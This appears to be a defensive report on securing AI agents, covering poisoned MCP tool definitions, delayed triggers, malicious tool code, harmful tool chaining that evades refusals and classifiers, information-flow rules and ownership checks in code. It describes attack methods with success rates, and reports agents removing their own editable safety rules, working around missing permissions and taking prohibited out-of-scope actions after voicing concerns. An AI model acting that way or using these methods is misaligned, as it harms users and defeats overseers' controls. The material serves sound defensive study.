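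A less noticeable attack left the legitimate tools unchanged and added another whose description presented it as a required step, such as one the agent had to call before sending the email. This worked in 59% of trials on average (78% for GPT-5.4, 62% for Gemini and 38% for Claude), and the agents still finished 81% of their tasks. The user would receive the sales report and have little reason to suspect that someone else also had the figures.

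In a separate test of timing, the description attack succeeded in 82% of trials when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had reached the agent, but in only 28% when it appeared just before the final step.

The researchers ran the same attacks on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Injected descriptions succeeded 74% of the time on average, somewhat more often than on the newer models. The attack that registers a false tool first succeeded 100% of the time on both generations. Better training can't help much against that attack, because the model receives a single tool with the right name and no information that a different tool should be in its place.

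#### Does an attack need both a name and a description?

Lee and colleagues claim that a manipulated name and a manipulated description are both necessary for the quieter attack. They base this on a tool with a neutral name and a neutral description, which no model ever called:

| Altered tool | Average success |
|---|---|
| Neutral name and neutral description | 0% |
| Plausible business name, reportedly without an injected description | 39% |
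| Description marked as a required step, with a name that copies no existing tool | 17% |
| Description with an instruction to call the tool before a real step | 59% |

The 0% result doesn't establish the claim that both elements are necessary, because that test removed both at once. Establishing it would require removing each element separately and finding that the attack failed both times. If the 39% came from the name alone, the claim is false.

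In one passage Lee and colleagues write that this tool had no injected description, but in another they say it carried a warning about what would happen if the agent skipped it. If the warning was there, the 39% doesn't measure the effect of the name alone. A separate comparison in the same study still suggests that the name matters. With the same neutral description, the attack failed when the tool was called "diagnostic_probe" and often succeeded when it was called "audit_logger", though they give no rate for the second.

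In another test, the "audit_logger" tool had no injected description, only an annotation labelling it read-only. The attack succeeded in 87% of trials. With the same annotation on other tools, the success rate averaged 6% across all four tasks, so the higher figure shouldn't be generalised. It still counts against the claim that an attack needs an injected description to succeed. These results support the MCP rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers.

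The figures suggest that tool names, descriptions and annotations can each raise the chance of an attack, so a reviewer who reads only the descriptions will miss some of the risk. The increase varies greatly with the model and the task.

### Poisoning that waits for its moment

An agent on a long task may make dozens of tool calls, and an instruction it read at the start can lose influence along the way. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned tools that activate only when a condition arises, perhaps many steps later.

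The attacker can publish a tool and plant text in outside material, but has no access to the victim's agent, its model or the user's exact request. The attacker does know the general kind of task and which tools such agents use, and prepares the attack on a different model. In one version, the malicious tool is presented as a way to repair corrupted text, and the attacker plants a garbled string in a source that the agent is likely to fetch. In the other, the tool is presented as a way to resolve contradictions between sources, and the attack is triggered when two results disagree. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the malicious tool when it encounters the garbled text or the contradiction. The study does not cover what the tool does after it is called.

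Zhou and colleagues call this property persistence. An attack is ε-persistent if, in every round where the condition holds, the agent calls the malicious tool with probability at least ε. An attack that works 90% of the time in the third round but never in the fifteenth is therefore 0-persistent.

By this standard, a plainly worded poisoned description does badly. The researchers placed the garbled string at each possible point in a 20-round task and ran the agent 20 times for each position. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the malicious tool from the start. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B called it in some early rounds, but its call rate soon fell almost to zero.

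Trigger text prepared with their method was much more durable. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the plain version never succeeded in five of the seven scenarios, while the prepared version with a planted string succeeded in 33% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario, and in 75% overall. The 75% is an average over rounds, so it doesn't mean the attack is 0.75-persistent. The sample is small, since the percentages imply five to nine runs per scenario.

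On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain description already succeeded in 40% to 100% of runs, and the version that waits for a contradiction beat it in only three of seven scenarios. A model that follows instructions this readily can be attacked over many rounds without special preparation. Zhou and colleagues also report that triggers prepared on the two small models worked on larger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the version that waits for a contradiction transferred less well.

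Among the several defences tested, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points for the planted string and 12 for contradictions. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text missed 79% of the attacks on Qwen. A red team that tries a new tool on a few short tasks may find nothing, because the condition that triggers the attack never arises. The team should introduce corrupted or conflicting data at several points in a long task and check whether the agent calls a tool it doesn't need.

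### An honest definition with harmful code

A tool can also do harm without misleading the model, because the tool's code runs with whatever access the agent's program has on the user's computer. A calendar tool might return the right appointments while also copying a file of passwords. In that case, the tool's definition is true but incomplete, and the agent had a good reason to call it.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, sort what such code can do into 13 behaviours, according to which property of the system it damages:

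| Property | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (private data stays private) | Sending the user's request and the agent's record of its calls to a remote address; saving them in a local file for later theft; sending out files; searching for stored credentials; using those credentials |
| Integrity (data and programs stay correct) | Adding false records to the agent's memory or reference documents; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading the attacker's program |
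| Availability (the system keeps working) | Taking over the processor; taking over the graphics processor; delaying replies; encrypting files so that the agent can't read them |

The first two behaviours are limited because the code receives the user's request only if the agent passes it in as an argument. An unneeded parameter can get the agent to do this, so a reviewer who finds a "context" parameter on a calendar tool should ask to see the code.

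To test whether scanners would catch harmful code, Hu and colleagues built 5,727 harmful versions of real tools that kept their original interfaces and functions. They ran a sample of 130 by hand, and all of them did both the advertised job and the harm. They also tested the scanners on 1,300 tools that only did harm, and used 1,147 benign code repositories to count false alarms.

VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, raised no false alarms but missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every behaviour. Cisco's MCP Scanner, which is made for agent tools, did well on one kind of threat, missing only 14% of the altered tools that sent the agent's data to a remote address. It flagged no more than 2% of harmless repositories in any category, but it missed every altered tool that added false database records or took over the graphics processor.

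Hu and colleagues then counted a tool as malicious if any of their six scanners flagged it. This rule missed about 8% of the altered tools and about a quarter of the purely harmful ones. It also flagged about two thirds of benign repositories, ranging from 51% to 82% depending on the category. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged benign tools and found nothing clearly malicious.

The combined scanner's overall accuracy was 81.4%. Flagging every item would have scored 86%, because 7,027 of the 8,174 test items were malicious. On a real platform, where benign tools far outnumber malicious ones, most of the combined scanner's warnings would be wrong. And if a tool runs on someone else's server, the customer usually has no code to scan.

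### Why an approved tool can change

When a user approves a tool, the agent program typically stores the decision but not the exact text the user saw. The server sends the tool definitions again each time the program requests them. Beretta and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for a tool whose description or behaviour changes silently after approval, and note that such a change doesn't necessarily trigger a new request for consent.

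In a demonstration by the security company Repello AI, a developer installs a harmless-looking tool for analysing Docker commands. The attacker later updates the tool's description with disguised commands that collect and send out the developer's SSH keys, which control access to other computers. If the developer has chosen "always allow", this happens without a request for approval.

Honest developers also change their tools to add features, fix bugs and clarify descriptions that models have misinterpreted. An agent program therefore can't treat every change as an attack, and a user who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. The attacker may not be the original developer, since someone else could steal the publishing account or buy the product.

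### Checking a definition before and after approval

The first step is to read the tool definition, preferably in raw form, because attackers can use invisible characters that the model still reads. Beretta and colleagues also had a language model look for suspicious instructions in their own examples. The model correctly flagged the poisoned examples they show, but they present this only as a demonstration.

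Zhou and colleagues gave a similar job to an auditor based on GPT-4o. It caught all the poisoned descriptions from five cruder attacks and raised no false alarms on legitimate tools, but it missed all those from SEAL and from two other recent attacks that make a tool sound attractive. The SEAL descriptions resemble ordinary guidance on handling errors or conflicting data, and a human reviewer might well approve them too. A clean result from an auditor therefore rules out little beyond crude attacks.

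Once someone has approved a definition, the next task is to notice changes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. The company from the accounts example could use this to fix the approved version of its invoice lookup tool:

```python
import hashlib
import json

def fingerprint(definition):
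    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

approved = {
    "name": "lookup_invoice",
    "description": "Return one invoice.",
    "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"invoice_number": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["invoice_number"]
    }
}

approved_hash = fingerprint(approved)
```

The function sorts the fields before hashing them, so a change in their order alone doesn't cause an alarm. The hash covers the name, description and parameters. If it covered only the description, an attacker could add a parameter unnoticed. Each time the agent program loads the tool, it recomputes the hash and refuses the tool if the result differs from the stored one.

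| Situation | Hash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds a parameter for the clerk's recent messages | Different | The program blocks the tool until someone reviews it |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake | Different | The program blocks a harmless change |
| The vendor's code starts copying invoices to another address | Same | Missed |
| An invoice comes back with an instruction in its notes field | Same | Missed |
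| Another server offers a tool called "lookup_invoice_v1" | Same | Missed, unless the program also checks the list of tools |
| The definition was already poisoned when the company approved it | Same | The program keeps accepting the poisoned version |

If the tool runs on the company's own computers, the company can also hash the program file and install only that version. This would expose later changes to the code. It would not catch code that was harmful from the start or that fetches new commands while it runs. With a remote tool, the company can check only what the server sends.

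A hash shows that a tool definition has changed but not what changed, so the agent program should keep a full copy of the approved definition and show the reviewer the differences. A reviewer can judge one new parameter for recent messages within a few seconds, but may just click "accept" when shown the whole definition again.

Checking tool definitions once a day, or only at the start of a session, can miss later changes. The WebMCP attacks changed the list of tools during a session, and the MCP standard also allows a server to do this. Lee and colleagues propose that the agent should have to check again before making a call whenever a tool is replaced or its definition changes, but they did not test this.

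### Restricting where tools come from and what they receive

Beretta and colleagues recommend connecting only to servers from trusted sources. A company that permits only a short list of servers would block the unknown publisher in the MCP Security Bench experiments. It would still be exposed if someone stole a permitted vendor's account, or if a legitimate tool fetched a file containing a malicious instruction. In the WebMCP study, the attack came from a third-party script loaded by a website that the user had good reason to trust.

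Lee and colleagues tested a rule that ties each tool name to the site that registered it and rejects a tool of the same name from any other source. It reduced the success rate of both replacement attacks to 0%. The rule depends on knowing in advance who owns a name, since otherwise it would protect whichever tool registered first. It also does not stop a malicious tool with a new name.

Limiting the data that third-party tools could receive cut the success rate of the injected-description attack from 59% to 0%, and the agents finished about as many tasks as before. In most attempts the agent still called the malicious tool, but no task data reached the attacker. This result supports David C's advice to limit tool calls with ordinary code.

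Zhang and colleagues had less success with a classifier, a second model trained to recognise risky exchanges between an agent and its tools. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but also reduced the share of tasks finished from 56.5% to 48.9%. GPT-5's combined score worsened from 53.0% to 46.7%. Part of the problem is that blocking an unneeded parameter makes the whole call fail if the tool requires it.

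Lee and colleagues enforced the WebMCP study's data limits in a test program outside the browser, and only against their own attacks, so nobody yet knows how well the limits would work against an attacker who had studied them. The limits also address only leaks. Restricting what the quotation tool receives wouldn't stop its description from changing a payment that the agent makes with another, legitimate tool.

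## Chaining permitted actions: the AgentLAB experiment

Tool chaining means combining individually permitted tool calls into a harmful sequence. It doesn't require tampering with any tool, and an agent can do this by mistake.

### Three permitted calls

Suppose the online shop's support agent also has a tool that summarises long customer histories. One customer, Ms Okafor, has moved house and asked the shop to keep her new address private. While an employee has her ticket open, the agent looks up her record, summarises it and emails the summary to a stranger outside the company.

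The shop permits all three calls. Employees may open the record of the customer whose ticket they are handling, and they may summarise any text they can read. The agent must be able to email outside the company to reach customers.

| Call | What the call itself contains | What the rest of the sequence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the record | A request for the customer on the open ticket | The session now holds Ms Okafor's private data |
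| Summarise it | A long text going in and a short one coming out | The short text comes from her record |
| Send the email | An outside address and a few ordinary sentences | The recipient is neither Ms Okafor nor an employee |

A check that looks at each call separately would pass all three. It could scan the email for card numbers, but it couldn't block street addresses, because the shop emails customers their own addresses every day. The shop can't forbid emails after lookups either, because the same three calls would be a normal reply if the recipient were Ms Okafor.

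Restricting the email tool to the address on the open ticket would stop this email. It would not have stopped the shop's earlier incident, because there the outsider had opened the ticket and the agent fetched someone else's record. Catching both requires checking whose record the text came from.

### The method behind AgentLAB

A chain can also destroy data without sending it anywhere. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress a patent application into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out all archives to save disk space. Each request sounds like routine tidying, but together they leave no copy of the application.

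The STAC experiments used language models to build such chains automatically. One model planned two to six tool calls in which only the last did harm, and another ran them in a simulated environment to confirm that they worked. The attacker, either the agent's user or someone who had taken over the user's account, knew the tools and data in detail. Li and colleagues gave each tested agent a ready-made conversation in which the early steps had already happened, so only the final call was left to the agent. They then tried for up to three turns to obtain that call.

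The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 chains and eight models. The success rate was above 90% for seven of the models and 77.8% for Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the ability to finish the task. GPT-4.1 both planned the chains and judged the results, so an independent judge would have made the figures more convincing.

The prepared conversation accounts for only part of this success. On 390 of the chains, the attack worked 95.1% of the time with the conversation and 72.8% of the time with a single request for the final goal. The conversation therefore raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points, but in most cases the agent would have done the harmful thing without it.

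The attacks also succeeded much less often when Li and colleagues used real MCP servers for files and web browsing and let the attacker read only the tool definitions. On 32 tasks, prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, against 12.5% when the attacker improvised. The researchers treat the simulated results as an upper bound for an attacker who already knows the system and the MCP results as a lower bound for an outsider. The MCP test used only one model, GPT-4.1.

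### What AgentLAB changed and found

AgentLAB is a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. Jiang, Wang and colleagues released it in February 2026 with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including office, banking and shopping systems. Tool chaining is one of its five kinds of attack.

The threat model for tool chaining is again a malicious user who wants something the agent would refuse if asked directly. The researchers checked that the goals were clearly harmful by confirming that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. An attacking model then asked the agent for one step at a time, for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.1 judged an attack successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious goal.

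AgentLAB took the planning and the trial runs from STAC. It added newer target models and let the attacking model rewrite a request whenever an attack stalled. Jiang and colleagues write that this rewriting makes the attack significantly more effective, but they report tests of it only for two other attacks.

In the table below, "persuasion" is AgentLAB's intent hijacking attack, in which the user tries to talk the agent into doing the whole malicious task. The last two columns show results for tool chaining against a defence.

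| Model | Persuasion | Tool chaining | Chaining with a safety reminder | Chaining with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
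| Average | 56.4% | 90.8% | 72.5% | 54.0% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute Claude's jump from 27.2% to 73.3% to safeguards that resist persuasion but miss harm split into small steps. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't fair, because persuasion had only 7 turns and chaining had 20. Against Qwen-3, successful chaining attacks took 8.5 turns on average, more than the persuasion attack was allowed. The researchers also found that attacks succeed more often with more turns, so the different turn limits may explain part of the gap.

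The reminder is a line about safety in the system prompt. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies messages as safe or harmful. It hardly affected persuasion, which fell from 56.4% to 53.5% on average, but it stopped a large share of the chains. This is odd, because a message classifier should have had little to flag if every message in a chain were harmless on its own.

One explanation is that some of the chains contained an openly harmful step. In the example Jiang and colleagues give, the user claims to be adding barbecue instructions to a travel plan, but the text explains how to make a bomb. A check on that message alone could catch it.

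False alarms are another possible explanation. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, it would interrupt about a third of all eight-message conversations. The AgentLAB defence results include only attack rates, so they don't show which explanation is right or how much ordinary work Llama Guard would block.

### Asking the model to watch the sequence

A language model could also review the conversation as a whole. Li and colleagues tried this by adding instructions to the system prompt of an agent based on GPT-4.1. Instructions to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of everything before it lowered the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it was back up to 86.7%. Instructions to summarise the user's intentions over the whole conversation did no better, with 87.0% after three attempts. Adding lessons from earlier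 attacks on the same systems lowered the three-attempt rate to 78.1%.

Giving the attacking model the exact wording of the defence lowered its success by 7 to 10 points. The attacker switched to arguing against the defence, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. A leaked defence prompt was therefore not the main problem. The agent could see the full history and still judged the last step reasonable, which is a good reason to put the check in ordinary code.

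### A malicious user, a planted instruction or a mistake

The same three calls in the shop could have different causes, though teaching materials often present all harmful chains as one attack. The employee, or someone using the employee's account, might have asked for each step. Ms Okafor's ticket might have contained an instruction that triggered all three calls. Or the agent might have misunderstood a request to give the courier her new address, and sent a summary of her whole record to the wrong person.

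AgentLAB covers planted instructions separately, under the name "task injection". The attacker uses harmless-looking calls, such as an email search, to connect the user's task to the malicious one. GPT-5.1 completed 94.6% of the chains users requested but only 21.5% of the injected tasks. Claude completed 73.3% and 0%, and Qwen-3 completed over 90% of both. A course that tested Claude only with planted instructions could leave students believing that harmful chains no longer work.

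The causes also call for different defences. A classifier that looked for instructions in tool results cut the injection rate on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. It wouldn't stop a malicious user, whose requests don't arrive in tool results. Neither AgentLAB nor STAC measured mistakes, so their success rates don't show how often an agent combines tools badly by itself.

| Cause | Where a filter could find hostile text | Whether the user's approval would help |
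|---|---|---|
| The user asks for each step | In the user's messages, if any looks harmful | No, because the attacker would be the one approving |
| A ticket contains an instruction | In the ticket | Yes, if the user reads the recipient and the text |
| The agent makes a mistake | Nowhere | Yes, on the same condition |

An investigator can usually find the cause by working backwards through the trace from the harmful call to whatever prompted it. The search should include the tool definitions, since a poisoned definition can also start a chain. In the FinBot workshop's three-call exfiltration exercise, for example, participants know the cause because they plant it themselves.

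### Following data through a sequence

Information-flow control is an older security method that attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs copy and combine it. *SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label that matter for agents. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive data is, and integrity labels record how much it can be trusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this method at Microsoft. One of its confidentiality labels is the set of people who may read a piece of data. If a text draws on two sources, only people who may read both may read the result:

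S(text) = S(source 1) ∩ S(source 2)

The program allows an email to the recipients R only if every one of them is in that set, or R ⊆ S(text).

In the shop, Ms Okafor and the employees may read her record, so an email to her passes the test and an email to the stranger fails. If the agent also reads another customer's record, only the employees may read a text based on both. The program would then block an email to either customer, which would catch an agent that had confused the two customers.

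The program applies the labels and the rule, so an attacker can't bypass them by persuading the model. But the program can't reliably determine which parts of the input the model used, so it has to treat everything the model writes as depending on everything the model has read. After two lookups, the shop's agent couldn't email any customer, even about the opening hours.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. The lookup result goes into a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can summarise the contents into another variable. The main model then issues a call to email that variable, and the program checks the variable's label before sending. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES hid only untrusted data this way, but a developer could hide private data the same way.

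A second rule in FIDES uses the integrity labels to allow a call with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. Under this rule, an instruction hidden in Ms Okafor's ticket couldn't make the agent send an email. The rule about readers wouldn't prevent the hijacking, but it would limit what the hijacked agent could leak.

Costa and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They counted 152 successful injections against an agent without the rules. With the rules on, the benchmark still counted up to 20 successes, depending on the agent. The researchers checked these by hand and rejected them all, for example because the program had blocked the call or the rules allowed it.

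The rules track data that the agent copies or rewrites, but they still don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent sends one standard letter to customers in debt and another to everyone else, anyone who sees which letter a customer got can tell whether that customer is in debt.

Malicious users expose a bigger gap. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a call send data if it satisfies either rule. Like Costa and colleagues, they assume the user is trustworthy. A dishonest employee's request would count as trusted, so the agent could email Ms Okafor's record to anyone. To stop the attacker in AgentLAB, the shop would have to enforce the rule about readers no matter who made the request.

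### One simple rule and the work it would stop

A developer who doesn't want to label every piece of data could start with a simpler rule. Once the agent has read private data, the program blocks any call that sends something outside the company unless a person approves that call.

```python
def may_run(call, session, ask_person):
    if not call.sends_outside:
        return True
    if not session.private_data_read:
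        return True
    return ask_person(call.recipient, call.content)
```

For this to work, the program must set `private_data_read` to true as soon as any tool returns data the company has marked private, and keep it true until the session ends. "Sends outside" has to include web searches, file uploads and page requests, since a web address can carry data too. The approver must see the real recipient and the full text, and each approval should cover only one call. If malicious users are a concern, the approver must be someone other than the user.

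This rule would stop the email about Ms Okafor whatever its cause. It would also stop a good deal of legitimate work:

| Task | Simple rule | Rule about readers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Ms Okafor when her parcel will arrive | Needs approval | Allowed |
| Give the courier her new address | Needs approval | Allowed if the address has its own label that includes the courier |
| Tell another customer the opening hours, later in the same session | Needs approval | Blocked, unless her record stayed in a variable |
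| Search the web for the fault she reported | Needs approval | Blocked, unless her record and ticket stayed in variables |
| Send her record to a colleague | Allowed | Allowed |

The support agent looks something up before almost every email it sends, so under the simple rule employees would have to approve nearly every email, and they would soon stop reading them. The simple rule suits an agent that analyses internal records and rarely writes to anyone outside. For the support agent, the rule about readers is worth the extra work of labelling.

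Neither rule would save the patent application, because that chain sends nothing. The company would need a separate control, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days or checking that another copy exists.

The simple rule can also fail if the agent saves the summary in a shared note on Monday and emails the note in a new session on Tuesday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that restrictions on data have to stay in force across tasks and agents. To do that here, the shop would have to store the private mark with the note.

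### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents based on GPT-4o could finish when nobody was attacking. They used combinations of the rules on integrity and readers, and the program refused forbidden calls without asking anyone:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
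| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The loss is large, and some of it is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures occurred because the model sometimes confused the variables. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

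Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair to the rules, because many real agents already ask a person before every call with consequences. They counted how many approvals agents needed on AgentDojo, and how many tasks the agents finished without any. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals on completed tasks | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
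| Asks before every call with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Follows labels and asks only when a call breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asking only when a call breaks a rule | 18.8 | 50.1% |

By this measure, the rules save work. Another version, Prudentia, gives the model the rules so that it can plan around them, and it finished 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval. The counts exclude failed tasks, in which the agents often kept repeating a forbidden call, so real users would probably face more requests. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people approve every legitimate call and reject every attack.

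They suggest asking the user fewer and better questions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email instead of asking about ten separate calls. But a user who overlooks a planted instruction has then approved everything that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is acceptable depends too much on the situation.

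*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more specific request for that purpose. Before sharing protected records, the agent has to name the records, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. It can also ask for a redacted version, but a language model does the redacting and could miss something. For Ms Okafor's summary, the approver would see that her record was about to go to a stranger, which the text of the email alone might not reveal.

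## Permissions beyond the task: a 2026 assessment of a consumer assistant

The shop's support agent needed all three of the tools it misused. Other agents have permissions their tasks never require, and these can also be misused, either through an attack or by mistake.

In July 2026 the American law firm ZwillGen, which also tests AI systems for clients, published an account of testing an AI agent that assists with everyday personal, household and business tasks. ZwillGen didn't name the product. According to the account, which Mondaq republished, the testers started with only the built-in chat window that any ordinary user has and gained full, lasting control of the agent's backend, the computer environment in which it ran.

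The July account is the testers' own description of a service they sell, and no independent party has checked it. ZwillGen's rewritten version of 28 August, *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), leaves out the consumer case and gives general findings from several systems. The omission doesn't make the July account false, but outsiders have no product name or logs to check it against.

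### What the agent could reach

The agent ran in a container in the cloud. The testers report getting root access there, which lets a user change anything on a system. The July text links most of what they reached to a particular permission or missing control:

| What the testers report | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Running commands in the agent's environment | The chat interface offered this as a normal feature |
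| Connecting to the container from outside | The network blocked one route out but left others open |
| Removing the agent's safety rules | The rules were in text files that the agent's own account could edit |
| Collecting passwords, keys and details of the internal network | The agent's environment gave access to them |
| Preparing an attack on another user's agent | The agent had access to email and calendars |

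The developer had also told the agent to act autonomously and be resourceful. When the agent lacked a permission, it looked for a workaround, so the testers had to supply little of the attack themselves.

The evidence is weaker for the wider service than for this one container. The testers had the agent write a plan for attacking its surroundings but didn't carry it out. They also had it write a message meant to take over a second user's agent, which they call a proof of concept. They don't report taking over any real customer's agent.

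ZwillGen mainly recommends putting limits outside the model, where the agent can't rewrite or ignore them. Its list of recurring faults also includes tools that are broader than the product's purpose and credentials accessible to programs that don't need them. It advises matching each fix to its fault: repairing a vulnerable server, retuning a model that never stops trying, and redesigning an approval step that lets a harmful combination through.

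ZwillGen suggests that testers give the agent a goal without specifying the steps, place an obstacle in its way and watch what it does. A good agent stops or asks. A test that dictated every step would miss an agent that works around the obstacle.

### Too many tools, too much reach, too little approval

The consumer assistant is a clear case of excessive agency. OWASP divides this into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and each needs a different fix.

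An agent has too many tools when some of them have nothing to do with its job. A household assistant rarely needs to scan a network for vulnerabilities, so the developer can remove that ability.

Permissions are too broad when an agent needs a tool but the tool can access more than the task requires. Snyk teaches this with an invented support agent whose lookup tool should return only the customer on the current ticket but can return any customer. The agent would be useless without the tool, so the developer has to limit what the tool can access. Snyk advises doing this in the authorisation system (the code that decides who may do what) instead of in the prompt.

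Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) describes an automated attacker that persuaded a financial assistant that a real transaction was an internal test. The assistant then withdrew $900 without asking the user to confirm. A financial assistant may well need a transfer tool, but a conversation alone should not be enough for it to move money. Palo Alto Networks was announcing a product for this kind of testing and described a single interaction, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

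Adding an approval step doesn't make up for the other two faults. In the consumer case, the attacker was the user, who would have approved everything. In Snyk's story, an employee reviewing the agent's email skims it because earlier drafts were good, and private account details go out. ZwillGen adds that an agent may split a serious action into ordinary-looking steps or describe it too narrowly when it asks for permission. The program should therefore write the approval request from the actual tool call. Snyk recommends a preview of exactly what will change.

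### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard example of a confused deputy in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics into a system folder that also held the billing records. A user without access to that folder asked the compiler to save some output there under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

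The compiler legitimately needed permission to write in that folder, but it wrongly used its own permission to carry out the user's request. Nobody had to break into the compiler, and the operating system detected only an authorised program writing to a file.

Developers often give an AI agent one powerful account on a database, and everyone who talks to the agent acts through that account. The database can identify the agent making a request, but not the user it is acting for. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* cites Meta's admission in June 2026 that attackers, without any malicious code, had tricked its AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts.

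Excessive agency makes a confused deputy more dangerous, but an agent with only the permissions it needs can still be a confused deputy. An assistant that helps locked-out users presumably needs some power to restore access. Removing that power would end the service, so the developer has to make the system check who is asking.

### Deleting a file safely

Suppose an online storage service has an agent that can delete files. Ana is logged in. File 812 belongs to another customer, Ben. Here is a weak version of the tool:

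```python
def delete_file(file_id, owner_id):
    file = files.get(file_id)
    if file is None or file.owner_id != owner_id:
        return "File not found"
    files.delete(file_id)
    return "Deleted"
```

The model supplies both arguments, so this ownership check establishes only that the model named the right owner. If a document Ana opens contains text that leads the model to supply file number 812 and Ben's customer number, the customer number matches the file's owner and the tool deletes Ben's file.

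In the sound version, the model supplies only the file number:

```python
def delete_file(file_id, session):
    file = files.get(file_id)
    if file is None or file.owner_id != session.user_id:
        return "File not found"
    files.move_to_trash(file_id)
    return "Moved to trash"
```

The server fills in `session` from Ana's login. The parameter doesn't appear in the tool definition, and the server ignores any value the model sends for it. The server gives the same reply for a missing file as for someone else's file, so an attacker can't use the tool to find out which file numbers exist.

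| What happens | Weak version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to delete her own file | Deleted | Moved to trash |
| Planted text makes the agent name Ben's file and Ben as its owner | Deleted | Refused |
| The agent confuses two numbers and names Ben's file with Ana as its owner | Refused | Refused |
| Planted text makes the agent name one of Ana's own files | Deleted | Moved to trash |

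The ownership check doesn't prevent the case in the last row, because Ana is allowed to delete her own files and the server can't detect that she didn't want to. The trash folder gives her a chance to recover the file. The service could also ask her to confirm large deletions.

Ownership is harder to check when an employee acts on a customer's behalf. The online shop's employees are allowed to open many records, so if the server checked only the employee's login, the agent could open any of them. The server should also take the customer's identity from the ticket the employee has open. An agent that runs overnight has no logged-in user, so it needs recorded permission from a specific person that covers a specific job and then expires.

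A red team can test this without the model by logging in to an isolated copy of the system as one invented customer and sending the tool server a request for another customer's file. A test through the chat might miss the defect for days because the model happened to refuse the request.

### Why a line in the prompt is not enough

The developer could keep the weak tool and instruct the agent in the system prompt to delete only the current user's files. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would not replace the check, because the model would be judging ownership from text that an attacker may have written. If a message claims to come from Ben, the model has no password or login record to verify that.

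The model may also ignore the instruction. Suppose each attack has a 0.5% chance of working, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the second Gray Swan contest. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can easily retry, whereas the ownership check returns the same result on every attempt.

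Models sometimes break rules even when nobody is attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that every model it tested for out-of-scope actions in its cybersecurity tests attempted them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

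The consumer assistant's instruction had another weakness because the agent's account could edit the file containing it. Making the file read-only would prevent those edits, but the model could still fail to follow the instruction.

### Tools that accept any command

The well-designed deletion tool works because its one argument is a file number, which ordinary code can look up. A tool that takes a shell command or database query is much harder to check, because the server would have to work out what a small program will do before running it. A list of forbidden words is a poor substitute, because the same deletion can be written in many ways, and a command can also fetch another program that does the deleting.

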